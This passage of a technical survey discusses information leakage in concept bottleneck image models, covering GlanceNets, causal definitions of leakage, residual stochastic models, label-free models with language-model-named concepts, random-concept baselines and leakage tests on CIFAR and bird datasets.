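GlanceNets also reject unfamiliar images instead of classifying them. Marconato and colleagues attribute the leakage in the odd-or-even digit test to using the model on images unlike its training data. A GlanceNet rejects an image if the image's code is far from the typical code of every class, or if the rebuilt image matches the original poorly. In their illustration, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because of its code and an 8 because of its poor reconstruction.

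The GlanceNets paper reports that GlanceNets are about as accurate as other concept-based models and better aligned. But rejection only addresses leakage on unfamiliar images. The knee models leaked almost the whole grade on ordinary test images, which a GlanceNet is not designed to reject. Training a GlanceNet also pulls each image's code, including its concept scores, towards the typical code for its class. This could lead the concept scores to carry information about the class label, although the concept labels counteract this effect.

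### Leakage as failed separation

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) extended this work to leakage on familiar images. It describes an image as the product of underlying factors, some of which the named concepts should represent. Leakage occurs when the concept scores also respond to the other factors.

One test for leakage uses pictures of a white shape on a black background. The concepts are shape and size, and the label is which of two opposite corners the shape is closer to. The test sets position independently of shape and size to rule out accidental correlations, so scores that capture only those two concepts shouldn't help predict the label. Leakage, written Λ, is how much the scores improve the best possible predictor's average log-likelihood. If the scores don't depend on position, Λ is zero.

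Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to representing yes-or-no concepts by continuous scores. On the causal account, by contrast, continuous scores have room for other content but don't leak if they respond only to their own factors. These factors can be more detailed than the labels. A score that reflects the exact size of a bone spur would count as clean on the causal account, but as leaking under a definition based on the recorded label.

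The guarantee needs strong assumptions. In its basic form, it assumes that each factor can change without affecting the others, and that the named concepts correspond to some of these factors. Bird concepts often break the first assumption, since recolouring a bird's belly also changes its underparts. Marconato and colleagues relax it by grouping related concepts into blocks and requiring separation only between blocks. Testing for leakage also requires images in which the other factors vary independently of the concepts, which is easy to arrange with synthetic shapes but rarely possible with x-rays.

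The paper's converse claim, that zero leakage means the scores contain no information about the other factors, doesn't follow because the argument applies a standard inequality in the wrong direction. A score for shape that also responded to brightness, for example, would still be useless for predicting position, so Λ would be zero in the corner task. Zero leakage for one label therefore doesn't show that the scores are free of unintended content.

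### A residual that responds to corrections

Marcou and colleagues accept that some information will lie outside the named concepts and try to make that information change when someone corrects a concept. In most models with a side channel, correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, so the correction can make the prediction worse, as in Verghese and colleagues' cancer example.

The residual stochastic model builds on the stochastic concept bottleneck model of 2024, which predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits. The distribution's covariances describe how the logits vary together, so correcting one concept also shifts related ones. The residual stochastic model adds unnamed units, called residuals, to this distribution. It then samples a zero or one from each logit and passes these values to a linear label predictor.

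With one concept and one residual, a correction changes the average residual logit to

μᵣ + (covariance / variance of the concept logit) × (corrected logit − μ_c)

where μᵣ and μ_c are the averages before the correction. Suppose μ_c is −1, μᵣ is −0.5, the variance is 2 and the covariance is 1. If a person marks the concept as present and this sets its logit to 3, the residual moves by ½ × 4 = 2, from −0.5 to 1.5. A residual logit at the average would then give the unit a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.38.

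With 20 residual units and a full-correction term, the model reached 68.2% on birds with 22 concepts, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic model without residuals and 64.8% for the CEM. On animals with nine concepts, it reached 91.8%, about the same as the CEM. (The bird result is also above the 64.8% of the network without concepts. But that network scored 68.6% in the full bird task, and removing concept labels shouldn't affect it, so other differences between the two set-ups probably matter.)

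Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%. The model was more accurate than the CEM after a few corrections, which is useful because people rarely correct many concepts. On animals, the first corrections made predictions of the remaining concepts slightly worse, but further corrections improved them.

With a 500-unit residual, corrections hardly changed the label accuracy without the full-correction term, but adding it made 500 units work about as well as 20. The shared distribution's contribution is less clear, because the main comparisons don't include a version whose residuals ignore corrections. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the covariances may be too small for a correction to move the residuals much.

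This model moves unintended content more than it removes it. Its twenty unnamed yes-or-no units can form over a million combinations, far more than the number of bird species. Marcou and colleagues did not measure leakage in the concept scores. Label errors still adjust the encoder, so its concept mistakes could carry information about the label.

### The remedies compared

The accuracy costs below come from different datasets and training set-ups, so they indicate the size of each cost but don't rank the remedies.

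| Remedy | What it blocks | Accuracy cost | Effect on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent training | Small differences between scores, and learned use of the encoder's mistakes | Almost none with complete sets; 17 to 24 points with very incomplete ones | Reliable, with no stand-in values to choose |
| Autoregressive hard concepts | The same | About 1 point on birds with all concepts; large when important concepts are missing | Better than plain hard concepts, since related concepts change too |
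| Side channel with an off switch | The need to leak through named concepts | Little when on; the same as hard concepts when off | Mostly preserved |
| Penalty on side-channel use | Dependence on the side channel, but not leakage in concept scores | 0.2 points in one face task; severe for linear predictors on digit sums | Improved |
| Minimal concept bottleneck | Irrelevant content; leakage about the label only when the penalty is heavy | Up to 4 points on photographs and about 75 on laboratory scenes | Best with a light or medium penalty |
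| Penalty on all image information | Some information about other concepts | Usually none, with gains of up to 6 points | Steadier gains |
| GlanceNets | Predictions on unfamiliar images | Little reported, but rejected images get no label | Not the purpose of the design |
| Residual stochastic model | Residuals that ignore corrections | None compared with the CEM | Strong, if training includes the full-correction term |

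## What changes when a language model names the concepts?

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. For the bird dataset, crowdworkers had to make nearly 3.7 million judgments. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so labelling them for the 4,505 concepts that one model now uses would take over 4.5 billion judgments. Many researchers therefore use other networks instead. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model, which compares images with text, scores how well each concept fits an image. This makes bottleneck models possible for almost any set of images, but it leaves researchers without the true labels that most leakage scores use for comparison.

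### A label-free model, step by step

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a trained image network, the backbone, which turns an image x into a list of features h(x).

The method first prompts the language model GPT-3 with three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the answers include "a long, flowing tail". Filters then shorten the list. Of the 177 concepts GPT-3 proposed for CIFAR-10, the filters removed three that were too long, ten that nearly repeated a class name ("a cat"), ten near-duplicates ("4 wheels" beside "four wheels") and seven that were barely detectable in the training images ("a mechanic").

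Second, the vision-language model CLIP converts every training image and every concept into a vector. CLIP's score for an image and a concept is the dot product of their vectors.

Third, a linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the backbone's features:

ĉ = W_c h(x)

For each concept, training compares the layer's scores for all the images with CLIP's scores. It standardizes both sets of scores, cubes them and maximizes the cosine similarity between the results. Cubing gives most of the influence to images with extreme scores, since a score three standard deviations above the average becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above it stays at 1. A last filter drops concepts that the layer can't reproduce well, such as "a coffee mug", and it left 142 concepts for CIFAR-10.

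Fourth, a linear label predictor learns the classes from the frozen scores. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class.

The result was the first concept bottleneck model for all of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On birds, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%.

Oikarinen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether each ImageNet concept's name fitted its ten highest-scoring images. The crowdworkers agreed in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for software-named units in the ordinary network. This is decent evidence about the top of each concept's range of scores, but leakage can occur through differences between scores anywhere in that range, which the ten images can't reveal.

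When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts again, accuracy hardly changed (71.9%), but the explanations of individual decisions could involve quite different concepts. They take this as a sign of robustness, though one would also expect it if accuracy depended little on which concepts the model had.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2022, also keep an already trained network. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's features, found using either labelled examples or CLIP's text vectors, and train only the label predictor. The CLIP version needs no concept labels but works only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder. An optional extra part predicts what the concepts miss, which makes it a side channel.

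Later papers reuse the label-free recipe with small changes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses much the same prompts and filters. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar recipe to chest x-rays, using GPT-4o to name the concepts and a medical version of CLIP to score them. It then splits each concept's scores into two clusters, "present" and "absent", so the model trains on yes-or-no labels.

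### Why the names may not matter

A label-free model has hundreds or thousands of continuous scores, and both of its trained layers are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the consequence the linearity problem. If W_F holds the label predictor's weights, then, leaving out constant terms, the class scores are

W_F ĉ = W_F W_c h(x) = W h(x)

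Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's features. Suppose the features are h₁ and h₂, and 3h₁ is good evidence for a crow. If two meaningless concepts have the scores 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, the scores add up to 3h₁, so a label predictor that gives each a weight of 1 recovers the evidence exactly, whatever the concepts are called.

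Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. Let the backbone have d features and let the concept layer have k concepts with random, untrained weights. Take any linear classifier on the features, with weights w. The average squared error of the best imitation that uses only the k concept scores is at most

v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The formula holds because k random directions preserve, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w, so nothing is lost once there are as many concepts as features.

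The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and its backbone only 2,048 features, but its sparse label predictor can't combine all the concept scores freely. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this model's predictions are independent of its concepts, though it does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the names mean anything. Tapli and colleagues call such models' behaviour independent of the concept set, which is too strong when the set is small.

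### Random words as concepts

Experiments support both the theorem and this qualification. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score bird photographs against phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. A linear classifier identified the species as well with 512 of these phrases as with 512 attributes from GPT-3. Its accuracy was still close with 256 random phrases but fell sharply with 64. Yan and colleagues suggest that the CLIP vectors of random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another, so together they preserve almost everything in the image's vector.

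Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did better than random phrases when only a few were used, because their meaning helped. When many were used, they did worse, because their vectors point in similar directions and so provide less variety.

Tapli and colleagues used strings of random letters, such as "yeoxs", and words from an article on Roman law as concepts. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, linear models reached more than 85% accuracy with either set, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the features. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), random descriptions of the classes worked about as well as a language model's when CLIP classified images directly, without a trained concept layer.

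These results make it hard to judge a concept list by the accuracy it gives. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that general, ready-made lists were two to three percentage points more accurate than lists from a language model on four networks, and attributes the gap to spurious associations in the generated lists. That may be right, but a list would have the same advantage if it just preserved more of the image features. A random control helps to separate the two explanations, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes one, drawn from a pool of random phrases.

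### Fewer concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models only at a fixed number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They recommend five, which is few enough for a person to read. Their model, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a network that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never receive a box.

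The table shows label accuracy in percent with a limit of five concepts per class, and the average accuracy over six limits from five to 30. The backbones are ordinary image networks.

| Concept layer | ImageNet, five | ImageNet, average | Birds, five | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, untrained | 41.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 73.4 |
| Label-free | 60.3 | 67.9 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| VLG-CBM | 73.2 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 75.8 |

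The five-concept limit works as intended on ImageNet, where the random layer fell far behind, but not on birds, where the random layer beat the label-free model by 15 points and came within seven of VLG-CBM. The bird backbone had already learned to recognise these 200 species, so even five random mixtures of its features per species contain a lot of information about which one is pictured. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at five concepts reflects what the concept layer has learned, but their bird results show that this depends on the backbone.

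The limit does make explanations more complete. Label-free models usually show a user only the concepts that contributed most. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per species in the label-free bird model, 49% of its predictions changed. The same cut changed 81% of predictions for LaBo, a model that applies its label predictor directly to CLIP's scores.

However, limiting the number of concepts doesn't restrict what each score contains. VLG-CBM's training labels may add information about the class. For each image, Grounding DINO receives only the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class, so a bird can't get the label "red head" unless the list for its species includes it. Sequential training normally keeps the class label away from the encoder, but here the class label helps determine the concept labels.

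### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues keep the large vocabularies and try to make the concepts matter in other ways. Before training, they check whether a vocabulary suits the images. They score each image against the concepts, convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out.

For the 100 ImageNet classes, the average entropy (in natural logarithms) was 3.66 with GPT-3's concepts and 4.50 with the Roman law words, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 39 and 90 concepts. On birds, the difference was much smaller, with about 74 concepts for the human-made attributes and 89 for the Roman law words. The measure can reveal an unsuitable list, but it doesn't show what a trained model's scores contain.

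To address the linearity problem, they give the encoder a hidden layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Their abstract places the non-linear layer after the concept scores, but their method puts it inside the encoder.) With random words as concepts, this model's accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell by about 25 points, while the linear model's accuracy hardly changed.

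Tapli and colleagues say that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but the last two steps, from the hidden layer to the scores and from the scores to the label, are both still linear and so merge into one. The drop probably occurs because a hidden layer trained to match meaningless scores discards useful features, though not all of them. The model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts, so its accuracy with random words must have been about 60%, while guessing would give 1%.

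Their third proposal recovers some of the lost accuracy, raising it from 82.3% to 85.5%, by training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier that uses all the backbone's features. This also rewards the predictor for using any information in the concept scores that helps it match that classifier, even if the concept names don't describe it. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that such models still need testing for leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses leakage more directly by adding a leakage penalty to the training loss and using a more flexible label predictor.

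### Machine labels against expert labels

Many concept vocabularies generated by language models contain concepts that no photograph could show. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists examples that passed the filters in published bird models, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse".

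The main comparison avoided this problem by giving every model the datasets' own concept names. The models differed in the source of the labels marking whether each concept was present. On birds, Grounding DINO agreed well with the datasets' labels (97% precision and 90% recall), while CLIP did not (53% and 58%). On celebrity faces, the best machine labels came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On synthetic scenes, no machine annotator had a precision above 32%, perhaps because computer-made pictures look unlike the photographs the annotators were trained on.

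The table shows what the trained models learned. The label score is F1, and disentanglement is DCI, one of the measures described earlier.

| Images and source of concept labels | Label score | Concept AUC | Disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes, dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic scenes, CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Faces, dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
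| Faces, CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Faces, Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Birds, dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Birds, CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Birds, Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The label-free models predicted the task labels about as well as the models with expert concept labels, but learned concepts that were much less accurate and more entangled. The models with expert concept labels also had better oracle impurity scores on all three datasets.

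The concept AUCs are strangely low, since an area of 0.25 under the usual ROC curve would mean that the model usually ranked images without the concept above images with it. The figures look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores only about the fraction of images that have the concept. They are still useful for comparing models on the same dataset.

The leakage column also needs careful interpretation. Debole and colleagues sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, they train one classifier on the predicted scores and another on the true values. Leakage is the average amount by which the classifiers trained on predicted scores outperform those trained on true values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

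The label-free bird model's scores barely match their concepts, yet they identify the species as well as the expert-labelled model's scores do. They must therefore carry information about the species that the concept names don't describe. This measure shows hardly any of that leakage because it detects a leak only when a score predicts the species better than the true concept value does. True bird concepts predict the species so well that a score can replace its concept with something equally useful, or slightly less useful, and go undetected.

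Debole and colleagues also tested a simple model trained on LLaVA's answers, and its leakage on faces was 0.99. The prompt may have contributed, because it included the image's class before the question about each concept. The class in this task was the person's gender, so an answer about lipstick or a moustache could have come partly from the label.

The study used small models as annotators, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to do better. Vision-language models have improved greatly since April 2025, so the gap in label quality has probably narrowed. Better labels alone would not stop continuous concept scores from carrying other information.

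### A model with hidden classes

Park tested label-free models for leakage in November 2026 and compared them with the latent class model, the design with hidden classes introduced earlier, which passes on only zeros and ones. In this model, the probability of a full list of concepts c is

p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | x, k)

Here πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to hidden class k. Within a hidden class, the concepts are independent, and their logits combine a part computed from the image with a fixed offset for that class. A correction updates each πₖ by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of black crowns and throats.

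The hidden classes have no labels. Training penalizes errors in the concepts, in the label predicted from sampled concepts, and in the label predicted from the true concepts. One hidden class grouped Brewer's blackbirds, American crows and groove-billed anis, which are only distantly related but all uniformly black.

Five corrections raised accuracy on birds to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model of 2024 and 76.8% for a plain hard model. The design can also tolerate mistaken users, because an answer that doesn't fit the others shifts the hidden classes only slightly. When a fifth of the answers were wrong, its accuracy averaged 93.7% over the whole series of corrections, and no other model exceeded 84.0%. As with other results on this dataset, each right answer is especially informative because the labels are species-level.

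### Shuffled labels and revealed concepts

The hidden classes depend on the image, so they could in principle carry label information into the combinations of concepts. Park checked for this with the two tests mentioned earlier. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images, and the second reveals the concepts' reference values at test time. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than guessing in the first test and improve in the second.

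The table shows accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10 has 143 concepts and CIFAR-100 has 892. GPT-3 named the concepts and CLIP supplied their labels, so the "true" values also come from CLIP.

| Model | CIFAR-10: none / 50 revealed | CIFAR-100: none / 50 revealed | CIFAR-100 with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class | 87.7 / 89.9 | 65.5 / 67.5 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 86.8 / 89.3 | 62.0 / 64.0 | 1.0 |
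| Label-free | 86.7 / 77.8 | 64.8 / 61.2 | 65.3 |

The label-free model kept its accuracy with shuffled labels, and it became less accurate as it learned the right values. Park concludes that the model leaks strongly.

Each test is somewhat unfair to the label-free model. In the shuffled test, Park had to switch off the filter that drops poorly learned concepts, because it would have removed all of them. In the complete method, the filter would have exposed the problem. In the revealed test, the model receives the average score of the training images with the same concept value, but its label predictor wasn't trained on these averages. Some of the loss may come from this mismatch.

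A third result has neither problem. When Park removed 97% of the concept labels at random, the label-free model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 2.5 points, from 64.8% to 62.3%. The hard model lost 4.4 points and the latent class model lost 6.3. The concepts alone can't easily explain accuracy that depends so little on concept labels.

The latent class model passes both tests, but the tests can't rule out all leakage. The encoder has nothing real to learn from shuffled labels, so that test doesn't show whether a model trained on proper labels encodes the class in its mistakes, as hard predictions on birds seem to do. As noted earlier, a rise in accuracy in the revealed test doesn't exclude leakage. Park's appendix says the model "shows no sign of leakage in these tests", which is more accurate than the introduction's statement that such models do not suffer from leakage.
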